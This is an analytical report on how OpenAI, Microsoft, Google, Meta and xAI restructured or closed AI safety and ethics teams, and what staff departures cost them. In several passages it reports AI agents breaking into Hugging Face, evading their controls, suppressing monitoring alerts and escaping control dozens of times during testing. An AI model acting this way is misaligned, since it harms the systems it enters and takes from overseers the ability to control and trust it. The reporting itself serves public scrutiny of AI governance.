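In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety into research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

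Chen explained the merger in the memo by saying that the demands on safety were rising, because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentator's newsletter, stresses that Glaese reports to Chen, so the executive in charge of producing models faster is also in charge of the people who check them. That is a fair worry, but faster releases are also an argument for the merger, because a separate team that sees each model only at the end has less and less time to find problems. Glaese had led OpenAI's alignment work, so the merger also put someone from the safety side in a more senior post.

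### Two accounts of Preparedness

In a February 2025 document for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI listed Preparedness as a team separate from its safety and alignment researchers.

Some of the authority related to the team's work was already shifting. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". A former employee told the newsletter that it was hard to know, even from inside the company, what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

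In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill the vacant post of head of preparedness. He held the post for about five months.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. It said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate subjects, such as biology and hacking, and that the company called this streamlining ahead of its share sale. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report and said the team still existed, with "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. Engadget apologized for its earlier article in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), which said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW also published the denial but noted that the Financial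 Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In both, senior people divide the work by subject, and Scandinaro, who now studies the implications of AI that improves itself, no longer runs all of it. TNW found no sign that anybody had lost a job. The remaining dispute is whether the people doing this work still form a team, with shared plans and meetings, or whether a spokesperson only describes them as one. OpenAI could settle this by publishing a list of the team's members and their tasks.

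The loss of experienced leaders is easier to establish. Heidecke, whose responsibilities had included the preparedness evaluations, left at the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal left the same month. Including Scandinaro, three people who had held senior posts in OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk left or changed jobs around the time the company was investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

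Dividing the work by subject also leaves it unclear who is responsible for some risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists four kinds of severe risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. The spokesperson's list covers hacking, most of the risk from weapons of mass destruction, and self-improvement, which is one part of loss of control. It names no leader for manipulation or for models that evade their controls, as the agents did at Hugging Face. The alignment researchers may well be responsible for that last risk. If so, at least two groups each see only part of the company's catastrophic risk, and the lowest-ranking person who sees all of it is Jain or Glaese, who both have many other duties.

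### What embedding gains and loses

Embedded staff hear about a product earlier than separate ethics teams, whose members say they often find out late or by chance. Because they work beside the engineers, embedded staff also know the system better and can get small faults fixed quickly without going to senior management. TNW says that a central team can become the place "where warnings go to be filed", and that many security organizations have moved their people into engineering for this reason.

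Numbers favor embedding too. Seven people could not have kept up with Microsoft's products, however independent they were.

The main drawback of embedding staff in product teams is that they become less independent. An embedded employee's manager usually wants the launch to go ahead, and also writes her performance review. A separate team gives her a boss with different goals and colleagues who will back her. It also gives journalists and regulators someone to ask. When Microsoft closed its team, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, said the company's earlier effort to embed ethical principles was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center (Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). Microsoft still had a central Office of Responsible AI, but that office wrote policy and reviewed sensitive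 cases, while the closed team had worked with designers on ordinary products.

Embedding also makes it harder for anyone to see how risks combine. Suppose a model is fairly good at planning work with dangerous microbes and fairly good at breaking into the ordering systems of laboratory suppliers. A biology lead and a hacking lead could each judge the risk in their own area tolerable, even though the combined risk is not. Having a central team does not guarantee that the right people will see a risk either. In May 2026 one group at OpenAI noticed agents behaving strangely, and the warning did not reach the leaders who needed it in July, even though by all accounts the Preparedness team still existed then.

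A company can get most of both benefits by having staff work in one team but report to another. Many banks put risk officers next to the traders but have them report to a chief risk officer, who decides their pay and can take an objection to the board. An AI company could do the same, with a small central group that hires the embedded testers, reviews their performance and reads all their findings. This costs more than either arrangement by itself, and product managers would have to accept a colleague they could not overrule by rank alone. None of the companies described here has announced such an arrangement, though Microsoft has parts of it, with a central office and staff in product groups.

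### Telling a redesign from a closure

Outsiders can look for four facts to judge whether a company has really redesigned the work. The first is who now answers for it, which the company should be able to say. The second is whom that person reports to, because a safety lead whose boss sets the launch dates is in a weak position to oppose a launch. The third is how many of the old team still do the same work, which excludes people who stayed in other roles, such as an ethicist who now writes product specifications. The fourth, which takes longest to appear but is the most informative, is whether anybody stops or alters a product after the change on the kind of grounds the old team would have raised.

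| Fact | Microsoft's ethics and society team | OpenAI's Preparedness team |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Nobody named for the team's own work; product teams and the Office of Responsible AI in general | Jain, with subject leaders the spokesperson did not name; no separate head |
| Reporting line | Transferred staff joined other groups, including product teams | Subject leaders to Jain, then to Glaese and Chen in research |
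| Retained staff | About 30 in 2020, about seven in late 2022, none after March 2023; many stayed in other jobs | No reported job losses; size of team unknown |
| Later decisions | Thousands of product reviews, with no published outcomes | Astra rated Critical, launch of a later version shelved, stricter monitoring |

On this evidence, Microsoft closed the team and separately expanded responsible AI work elsewhere. Its totals for that work grew, and the work now has a clear hierarchy. But Microsoft never said who took over the team's work, and it has not disclosed how often its reviewers change or reject a product. In 2025, Scott was one of two leaders of the council at the top of the hierarchy. Montgomery had cited pressure from Scott to move quickly when explaining the cut. Scott may be able to handle both responsibilities, but an ethics employee who wanted to slow a launch would still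 be appealing to one of the people who had pushed for speed.

Preparedness looks more like a redesign, mainly because OpenAI kept looking for catastrophic risks and acting on them afterward. About a month after the reported break-up, OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating, the sort of judgment the team existed to support. In August it made its new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. That monitoring had not been running on the model that attacked Hugging Face because, its chief scientist explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the fall it shelved the launch of a later version of Astra that had failed its safety tests.

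These decisions are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical about a week after the reorganization, so most of the tests were probably designed under the old arrangement. House Democrats had also written to the company about rogue agents, and a British regulator was watching the problem, so executives had strong reasons to be careful whatever the safety staff advised. OpenAI's published framework never gave the Preparedness team the power to decide, so breaking up the team might reduce the quality of the evidence reaching the Safety Advisory Group without changing the formal rules.

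A harder test would be a model with a less publicized danger, such as an ability to manipulate people, when Congress and the press were focused on something else. OpenAI has said little about who would be responsible for noticing the danger.

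## Why ethics teams and catastrophic-risk teams fared differently

OpenAI founded its Superalignment and Preparedness teams in 2023. In the same year Microsoft, Meta and Twitch, Amazon's streaming site, were closing ethics teams.

| Year | Ethics teams | Catastrophic-risk teams |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Google forces out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Ethical AI | None founded or closed |
| 2021 | Google fires Margaret Mitchell, the other co-lead, then promises to double its responsible AI staff | Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic |
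| 2022 | Meta closes Responsible Innovation; Microsoft cuts ethics and society to about seven people; Twitter lays off most of its algorithm ethics team | Anthropic uses its first Claude model for safety research |
| 2023 | Microsoft closes ethics and society; Twitch cuts its ethical AI team; Meta splits up Responsible AI | OpenAI founds Superalignment in July and Preparedness in October |
| 2024 | Google splits up Responsible Innovation | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October |
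| 2025 | OpenAI hires a head of ethics | OpenAI's post of head of preparedness is empty from July |

Twitch made every team that worked on AI products responsible for bias instead of relying on ethics staff, according to *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff raising safety concerns*, a Financial Times article reposted by Creatori di Futuro.

From 2022 to 2024, five companies closed or broke up six ethics teams. Microsoft was an exception in that its full-time responsible AI staff grew in the year it closed its Ethics and Society team. Both catastrophic-risk teams that closed in those years belonged to OpenAI, so the later closures mostly reflect one company in a turbulent period. Anthropic kept its Frontier Red Team but moved it into a new institute in 2026.

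Both ethics and catastrophic-risk work lost ground at OpenAI in 2026. The company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, merged safety into research and, if the Financial Times is right, broke up Preparedness. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July after less than a year. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, a person familiar with her role said that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no replacement. OpenAI replied that ethics there "doesn't live with one owner or team". Bakalar had similarly said at a conference that no AI developer should have just one person as its moral center, though she may have meant that the role needs several people.

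The same article reports that AI developers have been hiring more ethicists and philosophers as their systems become more humanlike. Ethics work may be changing in subject as well as shrinking. Bakalar worked partly on how people interact with AI and on whether machines could be conscious, which is very different from testing a photo-cropping tool for racial bias.

### OpenAI's vocabulary

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They left out footnotes and acknowledgments, grouped related words such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", and counted each group by year. They also read the articles that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

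Only 16 articles, or 3.8 percent, contained any form of "ethic", and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, and "ethics" appeared only because it was in his old job title at Uber.

| Mentions in web articles | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
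| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |

In 2024 OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 98 times as often as "ethics". This ratio is based on raw word counts. Some of the growth in those counts after 2022 may only mean that the company published more, but that wouldn't affect the ratio within a year.

In Wilfley and colleagues' table, OpenAI's use of the word "ethics" peaks in 2024, after no more than two uses in any earlier year. This gives little support to their conclusion that the company increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics, since there was hardly any earlier ethics talk for safety talk to displace. OpenAI wrote somewhat differently for academics, using some form of "ethic" in 31 of its 180 research publications (17 percent).

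Word counts are also only a rough guide to what staff were doing. OpenAI's posts about protecting children use the word "safety", although they concern a present harm. The word "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, but mostly as a technical term in reinforcement learning.

Still, staff who object to a product can cite the company's own words. An OpenAI employee worried about biological weapons could have cited hundreds of sentences, but one worried about fairness would have had to argue that fairness was a kind of safety.

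### Five possible explanations

Eight closed teams at six companies are too few for statistical analysis, and several causes could have operated at once, so these cases can't show how much each cause contributed. They can still rule out some simple claims. For example, Superalignment closed soon after it was formed, which shows that working on catastrophic risk does not by itself protect a team.

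Alignment research can make a product better as well as safer. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment researchers used human ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original, which was more than 100 times larger, and OpenAI soon used the same method for ChatGPT. Executives who had seen this had a commercial reason to fund more alignment research. But ethics staff had a business case too. Green quotes a LinkedIn engineer who argued that a biased product "might only cater to one population" and so limit its own growth. Superalignment's work was also about as far from current products as OpenAI's research got, yet the team received the largest public promise of computing power. Usefulness to products doesn't explain that promise well, but it better explains why OpenAI then failed to deliver the chips.

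The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also believed in the danger. Musk and Altman created OpenAI in 2015 to mitigate what Green, quoting press coverage, calls the "existential threat" from AI. In May 2023 leading scientists and chief executives, including Altman, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such companies could also recruit from an existing community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how career advice, web forums, forecasts and prize competitions spread these ideas. Musk fits the pattern both as a founder of OpenAI and as the owner who laid off Twitter's ethics team, though he also laid off half of Twitter's other staff. Belief probably best explains where catastrophic-risk teams first appeared, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI dissolved Superalignment a year after Altman signed the statement,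 unless he had changed his mind or cared more about something else.

Official attention seems to affect when a company announces a team more than how long it keeps one. Governments began asking about catastrophic risk in 2023, and by the time of the British summit that November, the subject had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*. OpenAI announced Preparedness a few days before the summit. But it dissolved Superalignment about a week before governments and AI companies met again in Seoul in May 2024. The ethics cuts are harder to link to official attention, because they had begun a year before the British summit, when no summit was in prospect.

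Ethics staff often criticized products that were already making money. Google refused to put its name to a paper on the technology behind its search engine, and Meta's Responsible Innovation team assessed ethics and civil rights on Facebook and Instagram. Warnings about superintelligence cost a company nothing in the short term and made its technology sound powerful. That changed when models became capable enough to test for catastrophic risks, because testers needed time before a launch, as they did with GPT-4o. This could explain why the two kinds of team began to have similar trouble in 2024, although the order of events doesn't quite fit, because Superalignment, which did long-term research, closed well before any reported change to Preparedness, which tested products. Even at Google the motive is uncertain. WIRED (2021) reported that Gebru titled her reply to the objections "Addressing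 Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she didn't know who had made them.

The most innocent explanation is that ethics teams were caught up in general layoffs. Technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs in late 2022 and early 2023, and Fortune (2023) described ethics research teams as among the first projects to go. Zuckerberg said Meta had hired many experts outside engineering and suggested it might cut non-technical staff, according to ABC 17 News' *‘It’s an especially bad time’*. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put the number of ethics staff affected in the dozens. Ethics teams were small to begin with, so the share of their staff who lost their jobs is more informative than the number. Google apparently cut its responsible AI team no more heavily than the rest of the company, but Microsoft laid off everyone left on its ethics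 and society team.

The dates are also a problem for this explanation. Meta closed Responsible Innovation in September 2022, two months before its first mass layoffs, and split up Responsible AI in November 2023, months after the main rounds had ended. Microsoft had moved most of its ethics and society team elsewhere before it announced its layoffs. Not all the teams were non-technical, either. A data scientist led Twitter's team, which tested the company's algorithms. Layoffs explain what happened to the teams at Twitter and Twitch fairly well, but they only partly explain what happened at Microsoft and are a poor explanation for Meta.

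Differences between the companies may have mattered more in the layoffs than the subject of the teams' work. Ethics teams mostly belonged to large public companies that were shrinking, while the new catastrophic-risk teams belonged to start-ups that were hiring. A fair test would follow both kinds of team through the same budget round at one company, but outsiders don't have the figures to do this.

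The most plausible explanation combines several causes. Founders' beliefs determined which companies set up catastrophic-risk teams, and pressure to cut costs and ship products made ethics teams vulnerable in 2022 and 2023. Catastrophic-risk teams faced the same pressure once they needed scarce chips or time before a launch.

### What each camp thinks of the other

Many ethics researchers think talk of catastrophe helped to sideline them. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. It holds that a focus on unlikely future disasters takes talent, money and attention from harms already falling on marginalized people, who are in effect told to wait. Some critics also object to the ideas behind the worry about catastrophe. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR after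 leaving Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI partly to the eugenics movement.

People who work on catastrophic risk reply that ethics research misses the largest dangers. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent, which is far too high to ignore on that principle. A team that checks a hiring tool for bias, however carefully, will not discover that a model can hack into a power company. A more practical complaint is that engineers can find it hard to turn calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model.

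Researchers have tested part of the distraction argument's claim about cause and effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they still considered more likely. In one experiment, those headlines seemed to make present harms look slightly less serious, by 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up found no such effect.

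The experiments measured only how individuals reacted to a few headlines, so they do not prove that the distraction claim is false, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post from the catastrophic-risk side, concluded. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. A government with time for one AI bill may have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks, even if its voters worry about both. But the other side has not shown causation either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success could have produced both the surge of investment and the fear of catastrophe.

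If catastrophic-risk work distracted a company from ethics work, executives would take money from an ethics team and give it to a catastrophic-risk team. This did not clearly happen in any of the eight closures. Microsoft, Meta, Twitter and Twitch did not announce catastrophic-risk teams to replace the ethics teams they cut, and the Microsoft executive who shrank the ethics and society team blamed pressure to ship products. OpenAI had no well-known ethics team to close when it founded Superalignment. Where competition for resources is visible, both kinds of team were competing with products.

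### Dependence on the same executives

On this view, the two camps shared the problem of relying on the goodwill of a few senior people. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, who led Preparedness at OpenAI until the company reassigned him in July 2024, had at one point been the only person there with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Google's Ethical AI team had similarly depended on persuasion.

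In 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT, according to TNW, and the company closed its video app, Sora. An executive following that instruction could see a fairness project or a study of superintelligence as a side quest, since neither brings in much revenue.

Safety and ethics researchers seldom collaborate. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted them by keyword into 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and only 609 on both, and found that 83 percent of collaborations were within one field. Just 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two fields. Still, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that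 researchers in the two fields variously attack one another, ignore one another, work in parallel or try to build connections.

This separation may make either kind of team easier to close, because each draws its natural allies outside the company from only half of the field. The two camps could ask for many of the same powers without agreeing on which danger is worse. The right to pause a launch, for example, would be equally useful to someone who had found racial bias and someone who had found that the model could hack a bank.

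## What departures have cost the companies and the people who left

Executives can close a safety team or fall out with its leaders without asking anyone outside the company. But if these teams improve a company's image, a public quarrel with them should hurt its recruiting, sales or relations with governments. So far, outsiders can identify many protests but few measurable losses. Companies' expensive problems have mostly come from what their AI did, regardless of who had resigned.

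### Google after 2020

Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people signed an open letter protesting Timnit Gebru's exit. The employees made up about 2 percent of the staff at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In March 2021 FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability in computing that published "Stochastic Parrots", suspended Google's sponsorship. Luke Stark, an AI ethics researcher at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google, and two robotics professors withdrew from a Google workshop. That May three groups, including Black in AI, which Gebru had co-founded, said they would no longer take Google's money.

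Google kept the money that protesters refused, so in direct financial terms it came out slightly ahead. But the protests reduced its access to potential recruits. Companies sponsor academic conferences partly to meet graduate students before their competitors do, and a student who saw professors refusing Google's money might have applied elsewhere. Nobody has published a count of such students.

David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, said he left because of how the company had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, who had been Gebru's manager and had publicly supported her, resigned in April 2021 and soon joined Apple to lead AI research. Google had recently moved the ethics staff out of his group, so the dispute very likely contributed to his decision. His exit probably hurt Google more than any other single consequence of the dispute, because he had managed hundreds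 of researchers and Apple is a direct competitor.

Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google in December 2020 to ask about Gebru's exit and about bias in large language models. Two of them, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, had introduced a bill on biased algorithms in 2019. They introduced it again in 2022, and Congress still hasn't passed it.

Alphabet's revenue rose from $183 billion in 2020 to $258 billion in 2021 and its workforce grew by 16 percent, which rules out a large effect of the dispute on the business. A smaller loss could be hidden in these figures, because advertising was recovering strongly from the pandemic and even $1 billion would have been less than half a percent of revenue. Any lasting harm was probably in hiring people for responsible AI, where Google promised to double its staff and then wouldn't say whether it had.

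### OpenAI after May 2024

OpenAI lost senior people to competitors. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. John Schulman, who was supposed to take over Leike's responsibilities, followed in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees and no product. Investors were evidently willing to pay a great deal for a departing safety leader, though they may have been paying for Sutskever's reputation as one of the most celebrated researchers in the field.

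The departures did not visibly hurt OpenAI's fundraising. A sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion early in 2024. In October, five months after Superalignment closed, investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Investors knew about the resignations, as almost everyone in the industry did, and still bought. OpenAI's concessions at the time were small by comparison. It released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements and set up a board safety committee that included Altman.

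OpenAI has also faced opposition from former employees through regulators and the courts. In April 2025 a group that included former employees, Nobel laureates and law professors asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company. They wrote that the change would "remove nonprofit control and eliminate critical governance safeguards", according to NBC DFW. They also warned that the attorneys general would lose their power to oversee the company, Fortune reported. Twelve former employees also supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *AI pioneers warn OpenAI's corporate overhaul could betray its original mission*, they alleged that OpenAI had used its nonprofit status to attract safety-minded researchers while privately preparing to become more commercial.

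In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had talked with both attorneys general. That October it made the commitments that let the board's safety committee halt a release. This is the biggest concession that former safety staff can plausibly claim to have influenced. Their influence is hard to judge because the attorneys general had the legal power to block the restructuring whether or not any former employee wrote to them, and Musk and several charities were also pressing them.

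Plaintiffs have also used insiders' statements against OpenAI. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), in which a man says the company's pursuit of growth nearly killed him, quotes Sutskever on Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and Mira Murati on his "creating chaos". It also says that the board dismissed Altman over safety concerns, but the law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded otherwise. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General, accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". These accusations come from parties with an interest in winning, but they show that a departing executive's private remarks can cost a company money years later, which could not be predicted by counting resignations.

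### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, with a two-page letter. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The letter is hard to use as evidence about Anthropic because a reader can't tell from those phrases which decision went wrong or who applied the pressure.

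Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, was more specific. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT and argued in The New York Times that it would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules", a prediction outsiders can check in a few years. Tech Brew also pointed out that Anthropic, in its own safety report that week, had found its latest model too willing to help with some serious crimes, including work on chemical weapons. Readers probably learned more about the risk from that report than from Sharma's letter.

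Three days after Sharma resigned, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. This shows that no investor was alarmed enough to pull out, but not that investors considered the resignation letter and dismissed it, since they would have agreed most of the terms earlier.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 got a very different reception. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, rather than on safety. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

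The second charge was more awkward for Anthropic because Coxon accepted that the company was sincere. Anthropic tells customers, recruits and investors that it understands the danger. Coxon agreed, but said that understanding the danger hadn't slowed the company down.

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though the true audience was probably smaller, because X's public counter records views and one person can account for several. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's agreement matters more as evidence than the number of views. A pretraining researcher knows how fast models are improving but may know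 little about the safety work, and Hubinger was in charge of some of it.

*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he could easily have waited until November. Skeptics have long suspected that warnings like his are a way to make the product sound powerful, which Coxon denied. People who publicly announce that they are quitting generally give up little by doing so. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show whether he was right.

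### How much of the political reaction Coxon caused

Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) found that lawmakers responded more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced it that month, but it has not become law.

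The bill predates Coxon's resignation. According to Reuters, Thune said in July that he had already spent a good while on it. The resignation may have given senators a reason to talk about it.

AI company staff had also been expressing concern publicly for some time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Sutskever and Schulman both contributed comments. With so many signatures, the statement was better evidence of what insiders thought than Coxon's thread, which came from one person. But the thread was easier to turn into a news story, and it appeared after the public had learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Coxon said "warning shots" like that attack had made agreements between American companies more achievable.

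Within a week of the resignation, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on slowing down, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. But OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and Anthropic had said before Coxon's post that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, so the resignation may have brought the announcements forward by only a few weeks.

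New laws may not even hurt the companies. The day after Coxon's posts, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. A rule that binds every developer could hurt a leading company less than it hurts a smaller one with fewer lawyers. Anthropic still filed to sell shares to the public, the event its investors cared about most, seven weeks after the resignation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

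On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The lawsuit could cost a company more than any other consequence described here, and it began with the Hugging Face attack. Bonta was investigating the attack by September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He served a subpoena in the same inquiry at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). News that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers did not come out until October 1.

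The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several allegations about safeguards:

- OpenAI puts protections into the models it releases, but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while training and experimenting.
- It tested models it knew were dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment", and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out.
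- It told the public that these tests took place under strict control, and did not follow its own internal policies.
- It has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own admission to Bonta's office, and would not give details of all the incidents.

Testers have a legitimate reason to remove a model's refusals, so the more serious charge is that OpenAI did this without a secure environment. Bonta is in effect alleging that OpenAI did not follow its stated policies, and asking a court to treat that as deception.

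The introduction to the complaint makes little use of former staff. Bonta quotes "current and former employees of OpenAI" on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" to show that the danger is urgent. He also blames the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Leike said the same about the culture in 2024, as did Robinson in 2026, but Bonta quotes no employees in the paragraph where he makes this charge. He bases the case in the introduction on incidents and on what OpenAI told the state about them.

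Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which OpenAI could cover with a morning's revenue. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation. If that were a million people, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

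OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. The objection is fair, because Anthropic's models had also entered other organizations' systems. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. Some of what Bonta cites comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other companies may therefore advise their clients to publish less.

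The dismissals brought OpenAI bad publicity. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted Altman's calls for a slowdown with the removal of "the very people hired to keep us safe". Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company disputed that account. Korbak and colleagues say their former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to speak. That would worry a manager more than the publicity, because the company would learn about problems later than it could have. But the claim comes from interested parties, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

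### xAI, a company with few safety staff

Musk's AI company, xAI, had few safety staff to lose, since its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to The Washington Post. If such teams protect a company's reputation, xAI's should have suffered because its team was so small.

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. Late that year users flooded X with sexual images that Grok had made of real people without their consent, some allegedly showing children. Governments around the world opened inquiries, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

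xAI lost less business than one might expect. About a week after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. WIRED reported that the posts led to xAI's removal from a program to sell AI to civilian agencies, but the company had its own deal by late September. In January 2026, investors put $20 billion into xAI even though regulators were already asking about the images. A month later SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it at a valuation of $250 billion. When Anthropic lost government business that February for refusing some military uses of its models, xAI accepted the government's terms.

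xAI is a poor test, though, because so much about it is unusual. Musk controlled both buyer and seller when SpaceX took it over, and few founders could raise money as easily in the middle of a scandal. The company might also have sold more to cautious business customers with a better reputation, and no one outside it knows how many of them chose a competitor. The comparison does suggest that a company with rich backers can survive for quite a while without the reputational asset.

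A larger team might not have prevented the scandals. Ordinary users found the problem with the image tool immediately, so staff with a day to test it would almost certainly have found it too, but it is unclear whether anyone would have let them fix it before launch. OpenAI had far more safety staff than xAI, yet it is the company facing California's suit.

xAI lost people too. By February 2026 six of its 12 founders had gone, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. Their reasons are mostly unclear, and Ba's farewell was friendly. Senior people leave AI companies all the time, which is worth remembering before reading a verdict on safety into every exit from OpenAI or Anthropic.

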